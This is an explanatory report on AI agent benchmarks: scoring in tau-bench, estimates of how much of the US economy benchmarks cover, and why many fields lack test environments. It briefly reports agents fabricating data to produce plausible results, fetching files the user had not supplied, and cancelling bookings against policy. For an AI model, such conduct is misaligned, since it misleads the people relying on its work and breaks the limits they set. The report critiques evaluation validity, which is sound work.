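# Benchmarks for AI agents across occupations, and the fields that lack public test environments

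## Agents, environments and what an occupational benchmark measures

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring attempts at them, and an occupational benchmark is one whose tasks represent the work of particular jobs. Most agent benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop use and a few customer-service systems. In those fields, any researcher can install a copy of the software, run an agent on it and reset everything afterwards. Researchers have no such copy of the systems used in emergency departments and customs offices, so much less is known about how agents would perform there.

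### How an attempt becomes a score

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools and memory, runs the tools the model calls and passes each result back for the next round. A tool call names a function and gives its arguments, such as a function that looks up a booking and the booking number. The tools act on an environment, which is the software, data and rules that return a result for each action. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and harness together as the agent. It makes sense to attribute a benchmark score to both, since both affect it.

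Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, write one step of the environment as a function:

(s, a) → (s′, o)

Here s is the state of the database before the action, a is the agent's tool call, s′ is the state afterwards and o is the observation, the text that the agent gets back. Cancelling a booking changes the state, while looking one up leaves s′ equal to s. In τ-bench the function is ordinary Python code, so the same action on the same state always has the same result. The agent never sees s directly, so it has to work out what the database contains from its observations and choose its next action on that basis. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and their results.

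A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, then checks the attempt. It may use a known correct result or a rubric, which lists what a successful attempt must contain. Xu and colleagues cite the programming benchmark SWE-bench, which runs software tests on the code the agent modified, and PresentBench, which has a model go through a checklist for each task. A task instance is one concrete case of a type of work, or scenario. In the emergency triage scenario, for example, a task instance could be six particular patients in a waiting room. The completion rate is the share of task instances on which the attempt passes.

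### A refund request, step by step

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

Under the policy, the agent may cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, it may cancel any business ticket, but an economy ticket only if the customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons. The cancellation tool does not enforce these rules, so the agent has to apply them before calling it.

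Suppose that a customer booked an insured economy seat a week ago, has since fallen ill and wants her money back. A good attempt would go like this:

1. The agent asks for her user ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling.
2. It calls `get_reservation_details` and reads that the ticket is economy, that she has insurance and that she has not yet flown any part of the trip.
3. It compares this with the policy, tells her what it is about to do and waits for an explicit yes.
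4. It calls `cancel_reservation`, and the database records the cancellation.

In the correct end state, this reservation is cancelled and nothing else in the database has changed. The check compares the actual database with this end state and also looks at the agent's messages. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the messages contained every figure the customer needed. Each is otherwise 0. An agent that cancels the right reservation but also adds a suitcase to another one scores zero.

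Without the insurance, the agent should refuse, so the correct end state is the database exactly as it was at the start. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They class this as a failure of task validity, the requirement that only an agent with the ability in question can solve the task. They also require outcome validity, which means that the verifier passes an agent only if it really succeeded. Doing nothing works much less often in the retail half of τ-bench, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty attempt satisfies 5 of the 115 tasks.

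Having a model judge the conversation instead does not obviously help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 attempts at the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one attempt, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy. The database check failed the attempt, but the model judge, given a polite and smooth conversation, passed it. The database check and the judge agreed on only 56.2% of all attempts, although the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it was run twice on the same attempt. In a sample of 120 attempts, human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A judge built on a stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the correct attempts.

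The database check can also give the wrong score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the right end state without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but still scores 1. Errors in the benchmark can also cause an agent that behaved properly to fail. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), researchers used two models to review failed airline attempts and identify those where the agent had followed the policy and the task was at fault.

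An agent's score can also depend on its harness. On the leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting completes 56% of the tasks with a harness designed for tool calling. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 18% for the same model and setting with a general-purpose harness. These are single runs on 50 tasks, so some of the difference may be luck, but it amounts to 19 tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that even the harnesses that come with τ-bench treat agents unequally, since one ends the attempt when the model writes a malformed tool call and another lets the attempt continue.

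An average completion rate also doesn't show how reliably an agent completes any one task. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k trials from the successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all the trials. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of 21%. In 2024, GPT-4o's pass^1 on the retail tasks was about 61%, but its pass^8 was under 25%. An airline that handles the same request thousands of times a week would care more about pass^8.

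### Three kinds of work test

The refund task tests interactive decisions, in which the agent's actions change the system it is working on. Many tests of professional ability do not work this way.

| Kind of test | A version about refunds | What the verifier usually inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Is this ticket refundable? | The answer |
| Deliverable | Write a report on last month's refund disputes | The finished document |
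| Interactive decisions | Deal with this customer | The final state of the system, sometimes the trajectory too |

Xu and colleagues treat question answering as the minimal case of agent work, in which the agent reads the supplied material and changes nothing. An agent that can answer questions can't necessarily deal with a customer, as a retail task in τ-bench shows. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent's instructions allow only one exchange per order and tell it to collect all the items first. The GPT-4o agent exchanged one item straight away and could then no longer exchange the other. It might well have quoted the rule correctly if asked, but a wrong action, unlike a wrong answer to a question, can make the right action impossible afterwards.

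Yao and colleagues also measured how much the written policy helped by deleting it from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's completion rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the weaker model had gained almost nothing from having the full policy. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows the difference between having the relevant knowledge and acting on it. A question-answering test measures only whether a model has the knowledge.

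A finished document may reveal little about how the agent produced it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents were far faster and cheaper than the humans, but they also fabricated data to deliver plausible results, and sometimes fetched other files when they could not read the ones the user had supplied. Wang and colleagues point out that an attempt can satisfy its rubric and still omit critical steps. In interactive work, the omitted step may be what matters. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, describe an agent that delivered the right parcel but failed because it had let the vehicle's battery drop below the minimum its instructions set for the whole trip.

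The reverse inference is no safer. A check on the refund database shows whether the agent changed the right records, but not whether it could choose the relevant cases for a report, get the totals right and explain them to a manager. Most jobs require some mix of these tasks, so it matters which tasks a job consists of.

### How occupations divide into tasks

Federal agencies use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* to collect statistics about workers. It places every worker in one of 867 detailed occupations and groups those with similar duties into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups.

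Researchers mostly take the duties themselves from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It builds on the same classification, and its current release, 31.0, has 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. (Studies often cite 923 occupations instead, the number that have a rating for the preparation they require.) Each task statement links to one or more of 2,087 detailed work activities, which are worded generally enough for different occupations to share. Those activities are grouped under 332 intermediate activities, which are grouped under a short list of very general ones such as "Getting Information".

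The United States had 2,814,000 customer service representatives in 2024, and O*NET lists 13 tasks for the occupation. The airline example fits one of them, which is to resolve complaints by such means as exchanging merchandise, adjusting bills or "refunding money". The others include keeping records of interactions, selling additional services, reviewing the terms of insurance policies and recommending improvements to packaging. One of the occupation's 14 detailed work activities, "Respond to customer problems or complaints", is so general that it describes a hotel receptionist's work about as well as it describes the refund test.

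A perfect score on refunds would therefore cover part of one of the thirteen tasks listed. It would not show that the agent can do a thirteenth of the job, because the tasks may differ in hours and importance.

It is unclear which occupation the refund belongs to. O*NET lists "Airline Ticket Agent" as a job title under a different heading, *Reservation and Transportation Ticket Agents and Travel Clerks*. The 2024 version of that entry has 21 tasks, none of which mentions refunds. Several must be done in person, such as checking baggage or helping passengers with special needs to board. Counting the occupations a benchmark covers requires choices like this, and two careful people could choose differently.

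Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because the data and rules were easy to make up from common sense. They left medicine, tax and law for later, when agents would be more capable. Two years later, Hu and colleagues found no existing benchmark that could show whether an agent can triage emergency patients, process customs declarations or manage a safety alert at a nuclear reactor. Researchers have tried to assess agents in occupations without test environments by having a language model simulate the workplace, by building substitute workplaces in software, and by collecting finished work from professionals who do the job.

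## Which occupations existing benchmarks cover

Three teams have recently used O*NET to estimate the share of work in the US economy that AI benchmarks represent. All three found large gaps, but their figures differ widely. One found that benchmarks cover 85% of work activities, while another found that they cover 5% of tasks. Most of the difference comes from what the teams counted, though they also chose different benchmarks.

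### How researchers measure coverage

Benchmark designers rarely say which occupations their tasks belong to, so researchers have to infer this from the text of each task. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to match each task's instructions to two sets of O*NET categories. One set divides work by domain, from 23 job families, such as legal work, down to occupations and tasks. The other divides it by skill, with O*NET's 41 general work activities at the most detailed level. GPT-5 can assign a task to several categories in each set. For example, it can file a task that involves checking how a company has categorised its expenses under both finance and office administration, and under several skills.

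The formula for coverage is:

c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

Coverage is calculated separately for each of the two sets of categories. It is the share of all paths in a set that the model assigned to at least one benchmark item, where a path runs from a broad category down to a narrow one. Each path counts once, however many items fall on it, so a large benchmark can have low coverage. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks and covers 8.7% of domains. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional deliverables, has 220 tasks and covers 47.8%.

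Two annotators then checked the model's tags on 90 random items, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix to the paper describes a different check, in which three graduate students graded 20 items from each benchmark and agreed with 92% of the domain tags and 93% of the skill tags. Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing, depending on what the user expects the agent to do.

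Agreement of about 90% is good enough to show where most of the items are, but it is weaker evidence for the rare categories. Legal work received only 0.3% of the items, so a random sample of 90 would usually contain none, and the check can't show whether the model tags legal tasks correctly. The formula also counts a category as covered if it has a single item, so one wrong tag is enough to make an uncovered category count as covered.

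### The concentration in computing

Wang and colleagues selected 43 benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble real work. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total. The team tagged a sample of 10,288 tasks, usually about 300 from each of the larger benchmarks, and compared the results with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations.

Existing benchmarks mostly cover computing and mathematics. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites 8,622 items in this field from the paper's chart, which would be more than four-fifths of the sample. Many of those items are also tagged with other fields, since 77.1% of all items fall into more than one domain. Even so, computing and mathematics is heavily overrepresented relative to its share of US employment, which the paper puts at 7.6%.

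The 7.6% share for computing and mathematics looks too high, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives 3.4%. The paper's chart shows 5.2 million workers in this field and 18.2 million in office and administrative support, close to the official ratio, so the 7.6% may be a share of something narrower than total employment. If the official figure is right, the imbalance is about twice as large as it appears in the paper.

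One might expect benchmarks to neglect jobs that involve little computer work. But several neglected fields are mostly digital:

| Job family | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark items | Share of US employment, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Management is the most serious gap of the three, because it is a large field and the furthest below its share of employment. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, gives management 676 items, which would be about 3.5% of the total that the paper uses and still only half of management's share of employment. Legal work also has few items, but it employs fewer than one worker in a hundred, so benchmarks that followed employment would not include many legal tasks either. Wang and colleagues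 also compare the fields by total pay, which makes the gap in management look worse.

Another language model produced the digital shares by labelling each O*NET task as digital or physical from a short description. An agent may not be able to do a digital task alone. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how researchers measure AI's effects on occupations, warns that a task that sounds suitable for AI may depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for the consequences. For example, approving a budget in a spreadsheet is digital work, but most of the difficulty may lie in the meetings beforehand.

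Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. "Working with Computers" has 6,840 items according to The Decoder, while guiding subordinates and developing teams have none. Wang and colleagues emphasise that benchmarks concentrate on "Working with Computers" and "Getting Information", which together represent only around 5% of employment. But almost any two skills would have a small share on this measure, because the paper divides each occupation's workers among all 41 skills according to how important each skill is to the job. The average skill gets 1/41 of employment, or 2.4%. "Working with Computers" also gets 2.4%, and "Getting Information" gets 3.1%. The near-absence of interpersonal skills from benchmarks is better evidence of a problem, since most jobs need them.

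### Mercor's map of tasks and working hours

*A benchmark map of the US economy*, published by the company Mercor in October 2026, gives a much less favorable estimate. It uses the same tagging method but counts individual O*NET tasks. It covers 29 benchmarks, which Mercor chose because they require agentic work, resemble what businesses need and are still difficult for the best models. Benchmarks other than Mercor's own also had to have at least 25 public tasks. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks from each job family so that programming and research would not dominate.

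A task counts as covered if a language model has matched at least five benchmark items to it. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks meet this standard, and they belong to 208 of 923 occupations. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, compared with 21 of 56 in management, 9 of 62 in education and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

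Benchmarks cover a surprising five of the seven legal occupations. This is compatible with law's tiny share of items in the earlier study, because the family is small and five items on one task are enough for an occupation to count as covered. Mercor finds that the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly touch those of legal secretaries or court clerks, although language models could save time in all three jobs. O*NET puts the secretaries and clerks under office and administrative support, so figures for the legal family alone don't show this gap. Mercor also finds that tasks are more likely to be covered in occupations with larger total wage bills. Smaller, middle-income office jobs tend to lack coverage.

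The most striking claim on the map is that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. O*NET does not record how long workers spend on each task, so Mercor relies on estimates from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They calculate the daily time for a task as:

s = f × w

f is how often a worker does the task each day, and w is how long it takes each time. A task that takes 90 minutes and comes up twice a day takes three hours a day. The frequencies come from O*NET's surveys of workers. For the durations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks within an occupation and pick the one that would take longer. They turned these comparisons into a ranking, then solved for durations that follow the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find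 a solution.

To check the durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The correlation between the workers' ranking and the ranking by duration (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.50 and 0.66. Individual workers agreed with their group's consensus about as closely. The lowest correlation, for customer service representatives, narrowly missed statistical significance. All five were office occupations, and the researchers tested only the order of the durations, not the number of hours. The researchers' time shares also have a correlation of only 0.55 with an earlier set obtained by asking a model directly.

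An occupation can look very different when its tasks are weighted by the time they take. Actuaries could use language models to save substantial time on 37% of their tasks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up 89% of actuaries' hours. For massage therapists, the figures are 44% of tasks and 16% of hours. The 90% on Mercor's map is therefore a rough estimate, but even if it is off by a fairly large amount, benchmarks would still miss most working hours.

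The 90% includes physical work that agents can't do by calling software tools. Food preparation, transport, production, construction, repair, cleaning and farming together employ 34% of US workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and such agents can't do most of that work. A fairer comparison might use only the tasks that involve a computer, of which Wang and colleagues count 5,806. Even if all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks were among them, coverage would be 16%, leaving 84% of the computer-based tasks with fewer than five items each.

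Mercor acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete and that this lowers the estimate by an unknown amount. The limit per job family also lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software engineering. Because Mercor leaves out saturated benchmarks, which the best models have nearly solved, some tasks that look untested may be ones that agents already do well.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies professional experts to AI laboratories and makes the APEX benchmarks. It stands to gain if laboratories believe they need more tests written by professionals. The map includes APEX, and nobody outside Mercor can check how the model tagged the unpublished APEX items. Mercor's own experts checked the tagging only on APEX. None of this makes the estimate wrong, and including APEX can only make the gap smaller, but it would be good to have the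 same count from a group without a commercial interest.

### Coverage of digital work

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, used a language model to screen O*NET's 1,016 occupations for work that people do at a computer and whose results others can check objectively. This excluded physical work and left 117 occupation codes. They grouped these by type of work and added some newer fields that the official classification lacks, which gave 55 subdomains. Thirteen of the 55 had no coverage in any of the 16 earlier benchmarks they examined.

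That leaves 42 subdomains, or 76%, with some coverage, much more than on Mercor's map. This is partly because the screening excludes from the total fields whose results are hard to check, which are also harder to build benchmarks for. The figure therefore can't show how much of the economy lacks benchmarks, but it does show that gaps remain even among the fields that should be easiest to test.

The comparison also defines benchmarks broadly. It includes MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic subjects, which covers 26 subdomains, more than any other earlier benchmark listed. GDPval covers 16, SWE-bench and the desktop benchmark OSWorld cover five each, and WebArena, which tests agents on six web applications, covers four. An exam on a subject is much easier to write than an environment for working in it, so most of the breadth comes from tests that do not require taking actions.

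Sun and colleagues classified each benchmark by the subjects, applications or occupations it lists rather than by its individual items, which can greatly change the measured coverage. They give WebArena 4 of 55 subdomains, but Wang and colleagues tagged 300 of its items and found 9 of 23 job families. People in many jobs use shopping sites and edit web pages, so a model that sees only the instruction could assign it to many occupations. Sun and colleagues also designed the 55 subdomains for their own benchmark, which therefore covers all of them.

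### Why the figures differ so much

Suppose a job family consists of lawyers and paralegals, with ten tasks each. A benchmark has twelve items. The agent must draft a contract in eight of them and summarise a court decision in the other four. Both are lawyers' tasks.

- The benchmark covers the only job family, so coverage is 100%.
- It covers one of the two occupations, which is 50%.
- It has at least one item for two of the twenty tasks, which is 10%.
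- It has at least five items for one of the twenty tasks, which is 5%.

If lawyers spend three hours of a seven-hour day drafting contracts, and there are as many paralegals as lawyers, that task also accounts for 3 of every 14 hours the two groups work, or 21%. All five figures correctly describe the same twelve items.

Wang and colleagues report that their 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. The domain figure almost certainly means 13 of 23 job families, since the domain figure for every single benchmark in the paper is also a multiple of 1/23. Similarly, the skill figure is 35 of the 41 work activities. Because the paper defines coverage as a share of paths, and the domain paths extend down to tasks, a reader could easily conclude that more than half of computer-based tasks have a benchmark.

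In Mercor's map, benchmarks cover 16 of 22 job families (73%). This is higher than the 56.5%, even though the map includes fewer benchmarks and requires five items instead of one. The figures "more than half" and "about 5%" seem to conflict mostly because they use different units.

More benchmarks do not guarantee more coverage. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities, but 17 physical and managerial activities have none.

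| Source | Benchmarks | Unit | Number covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 43 | Work activities | 35 of 41 | 85% |
| Sun and colleagues | 16 | Digital subdomains | 42 of 55 | 76% |
| Mercor | 29 | Job families | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* | 452 | Work activities | 24 of 41 | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | 43 | Job families | 13 of 23 | 57% |
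| Mercor | 29 | Occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Mercor | 29 | Tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |

The unit isn't the only reason the figures differ. Mercor's threshold of five items lowers its figures, but also makes them less sensitive to tagging errors. If a model tags thousands of items and gets a tenth of them wrong, it will put a few in categories where they don't belong, and a threshold of one would count each of those categories as covered. Mercor also leaves out saturated benchmarks, which lowers its figures further. But it deliberately chose benchmarks from a range of fields, which probably helps explain why it found more job families than a study with 43 benchmarks, many of them about programming or web browsing.

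The count of tasks is the most useful for deciding which occupations still need a test, because a job family can look well covered when benchmarks miss almost all of its work. This count also depends most on the tagging, since a model can confuse two similar tasks much more easily than it can confuse law with construction.

### What a covered occupation may still lack

Even an accurate tag shows only that an item relates to a type of work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* counts 21 benchmarks towards "Assisting and Caring for Others", including MMLU and several of its variants. It counts two towards "Developing Objectives and Strategies", and one of them is the bar exam, which a model could pass without setting any objectives.

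A benchmark can also cover very little of an occupation's work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's intermediate-level O*NET activities its items involve. Its 114 items for economists involve two of their ten activities, and its 117 for purchasing coordinators involve one of ten. Mercor's threshold would be easy to meet with that many items, and both occupations could appear on a map as covered.

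Benchmark items are often simpler than the actual work. Wang and colleagues find that 27% of items involve only one skill and only 8.5% span more than three domains. A real task is more likely to require several skills at once, as the refund request did.

These counts also do not separate deliverables from interactive decisions. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 11 of the 23 job families, but its tasks require finished work rather than interactive decisions. The share of occupations in which researchers can test an agent on the systems workers use is probably smaller than any of the occupation figures suggests.

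## Why some fields have public test environments and others do not

To test an agent on the systems that workers use, researchers need a copy of the software, realistic records, a way to undo the agent's actions and a way to check whether it did the job properly. Open-source programmers publish most of this as a normal part of their work, while hospitals and customs offices publish almost none of it, for several reasons.

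### What stands in the way

Much professional software requires a paid licence. Even a cheap licence is awkward for a public benchmark, because everyone who runs the tests has to buy one. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 desktop tasks for Ubuntu, a free Linux-based operating system. It adapts only 43 of them for Windows, and for copyright reasons anyone who runs those has to activate Windows first.

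Other systems are open only to members of an organisation that has bought them. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), a project that turns existing software into test environments, mentions Epic, which hospitals use for patient records, and Slate, which universities use for admissions. Anyone can open a free account with Slack or Zoom, but the software runs on the company's servers, where a researcher can't freeze or reset it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided live websites for this reason. Their content and settings change, and they challenge automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, so two agents tested a month apart would not face the same test. The owner may also refuse to let agents use the site. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI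 about the environments that AI laboratories use for training.

Software is also of little use without records. A radiology program needs annotated scans, and an accounting system needs a history of transactions. Some public collections of scans exist, but a hospital can't simply publish its patients' files, and a tax office can't publish tax returns. Researchers can invent records instead if they know what real ones look like, including the mistakes and gaps.

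Some programs need special hardware. AndroidAPS, an app for controlling insulin pumps, is free, but it does nothing useful without a pump. Researchers could simulate the pump, but they would have to show that the simulation behaves like a real pump.

Testing an agent means letting it fail repeatedly from the same starting point, but many actions at work cannot be undone. OSWorld runs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that researchers can restore to a saved state, but a patient who has received the wrong drug cannot be restored in this way. Testing on a good copy of the system would remove the danger, so irreversibility matters most where no copy exists and agents can only be tested on the live system.

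A test environment needs a way to judge an agent's work, and even a perfect copy of a hospital's software would not show whether the agent had put the right patient first. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) say in *SWE-bench* that programming appealed to them because solutions are easy to verify with unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that objectives in management are often ambiguous and that results may depend on a long series of earlier decisions. Programming has a milder version of this problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same unit tests although some are better designed.

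### How the early benchmarks followed availability

The four benchmarks that shaped AI agent evaluation date from 2023 and 2024, and the models first tested on them are long obsolete. But the way these benchmarks were built still explains much of why some fields have public test environments and others do not.

WebArena came first, in July 2023. Zhou and colleagues reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picked the four most prominent kinds of site: shops, forums, platforms for developing software and tools for managing a site's content. Radiologists would have had different histories and might have picked other kinds of site. For each kind, Zhou and colleagues found open-source software, installed it, imported data from real sites and wrote scripts to reset everything. Adding a domain means repeating these steps, then creating user accounts with suitable permissions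 and writing tasks and checks. If there is no open-source equivalent of the software a customs office uses, the work could stall at the first step.

SWE-bench followed in October 2023 and needed far less manual work. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Adding another Python project would take very little human effort, because its developers have already published the problems, the solutions and the tests that check them. The method doesn't extend to accounting, because nobody publishes a company's books together with tests that fail until an accountant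 has corrected them.

OSWorld (Xie et al., April 2024) uses mostly open-source desktop programs because they are easier to set up and inspect automatically. The benchmark can include any program that runs in a virtual machine, but each task requires files, a starting state and usually its own check. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark, or nearly five hours per task. They wrote 134 checking functions and sometimes had to reverse-engineer a program to find out what the agent had done in it.

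Hu and colleagues describe τ-bench, from June 2024, as confined to the retail and airline interfaces that were available. That is slightly misleading, since no airline supplied anything. Yao and colleagues wrote the systems themselves. Adding a domain takes three stages:

1. Design the database, tools and policy by hand. Even a minimally realistic domain needs dozens of them.
2. Have a language model write code that fills the database, and correct its mistakes.
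3. Write each customer's instructions, run an agent on them and revise them until only one final database is correct. If the instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time.

The last stage is slow. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected all those with low success rates.

Others have since extended τ-bench, but only modestly. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that τ-bench's successor added 114 tasks in telecom support. *CAST* (2026) reports that another extension, τ-trait, has 18 telecom tasks and 20 telehealth tasks. The telehealth tasks show that a team can write a health domain by hand, but at this rate, covering dozens of occupations would take many years.

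### How much software researchers can sandbox

Aggarwal and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how often these barriers apply. They had a language model list the kinds of software that 894 O*NET occupations use and the main products of each kind, which gave about 16,600 programs. A program counted as suitable for a sandbox, an isolated copy in which an agent can do no harm, if it met four criteria:

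- It runs on the researcher's own machines, without an online account.
- It is free to use.
- It has a graphical interface.
- It needs no hardware that researchers can't simulate.

About 3,400 programs passed, roughly one in five.

| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an organisation's account | 4,651 | 28% |
| Requires a free online account | 3,279 | 20% |
| Requires special hardware | about 661 | 4% |
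| Fails on price, interface, operating system or installation | about 4,600 | 28% |
| Suitable for a sandbox | about 3,400 | 20% |

Account requirements exclude almost half of the programs, and hardware requirements exclude very few. The table understates the effect of licences because a program that needs both a licence and an organisation's account appears only in the first row.

The one-in-five figure does not measure how much professional work researchers can test, because it gives a program with a handful of users the same weight as Excel and leaves out programs without a graphical interface, which are often the easiest for agents to use. Even when a program is free and can run in a sandbox, it may lack realistic records or a good way to check the result.

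To decide which programs mattered most, Aggarwal and colleagues estimated how much of US gross domestic product (GDP) depends on each:

GDP_software = Σ GDP_occ × p_computer × s_category × s_software

The sum runs over all occupations. GDP_occ is the occupation's share of national output, calculated as its total wages times the ratio of GDP to all wages. p_computer is the fraction of the occupation's work that involves a computer, s_category is the share of that computer work done with one kind of software, and s_software is the program's share within that kind.

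Suppose 100,000 analysts earn $80,000 each, or $8 billion in total, and GDP is 2.5 times total wages. The occupation accounts for $20 billion of GDP. If 60% of its work involves a computer, 30% of that involves spreadsheets, and one program has 80% of spreadsheet use, the program's share is $20 billion × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = $2.88 billion. A second occupation might add $0.4 billion, for a total of $3.28 billion. This total is the value of the work people do with the program, not what they pay for it.

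A language model estimated the last two shares, and errors in them multiply, so if both are 25% too high, the result is 56% too high. The formula also assumes that a dollar of wages corresponds to the same amount of output for a teacher as for an oil refinery operator. Aggarwal and colleagues use the figures only as a rough guide to what to include, and ask others not to cite their ranking of products.

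Only 100 of the 500 places on the list went to the programs with the highest GDP. Another 200 went to fields such as healthcare, education and engineering, 116 were used to spread the list across all 22 major occupational groups, and the rest filled remaining gaps. The computing budget was enough to build environments for 200 programs.

### What a substitute leaves out

When a program on the list failed the criteria, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced it with the closest suitable program of the same kind. For example, the Bloomberg Terminal, which financial professionals use for market data and trading, had an estimated GDP of $79.5 billion, and another program took its place. Aggarwal and colleagues made about 429 such substitutions in selecting about 488 programs, so programs were often included because of the economic importance of software that isn't in the collection.

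Some free programs are better substitutes for commercial software than others. LibreOffice Calc does most of what an ordinary Excel user needs, although the menus differ. A free program for analysing shares may resemble the Bloomberg Terminal on screen, but it lacks the data that people pay Bloomberg for. A fresh copy of an open-source medical records system would lack the local settings, staff permissions and years of entries in a hospital's own system.

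There is little direct evidence on whether agents' scores carry over from one operating system to another. Xie and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4V on matching Ubuntu and Windows tasks. It completed 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.7. They conclude that insights from one system transfer reliably to the other. This is too optimistic, because with 43 tasks those rates amount to about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows, too few to support a reliable correlation. The question matters for office work because *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) puts Windows' market share at 73%.

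A training experiment gives more reason to doubt that skill with free software carries over to commercial software. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a quarter or a half of their 200 programs and compared it with one trained on all of them. The partly trained model achieved 65–87% of the gain from full training on programs it had practised with, but only 22–27% on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that larger models may generalise better, and moving between close substitutes should be easier than moving to an arbitrary new program. They regard it as an open question how well performance on free software predicts performance on commercial software.

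AI laboratories can pay companies to build closer imitations of products such as Slack, SAP and the Bloomberg Terminal. Website clones often cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. People who spoke to Barber and Denain put a high-quality copy of a complex product at around $300,000 and each task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a Slack clone with 100 tasks would cost between $320,000 and $500,000.

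Some fields that lack a public environment probably have private ones. These are of little use to outside researchers, and laboratories want them mainly for training. An employee of a company that makes them estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Paying for an environment doesn't guarantee quality either. A laboratory researcher complained that many of the clones on offer are too buggy to be useful.

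### Whether convenience explains the gap

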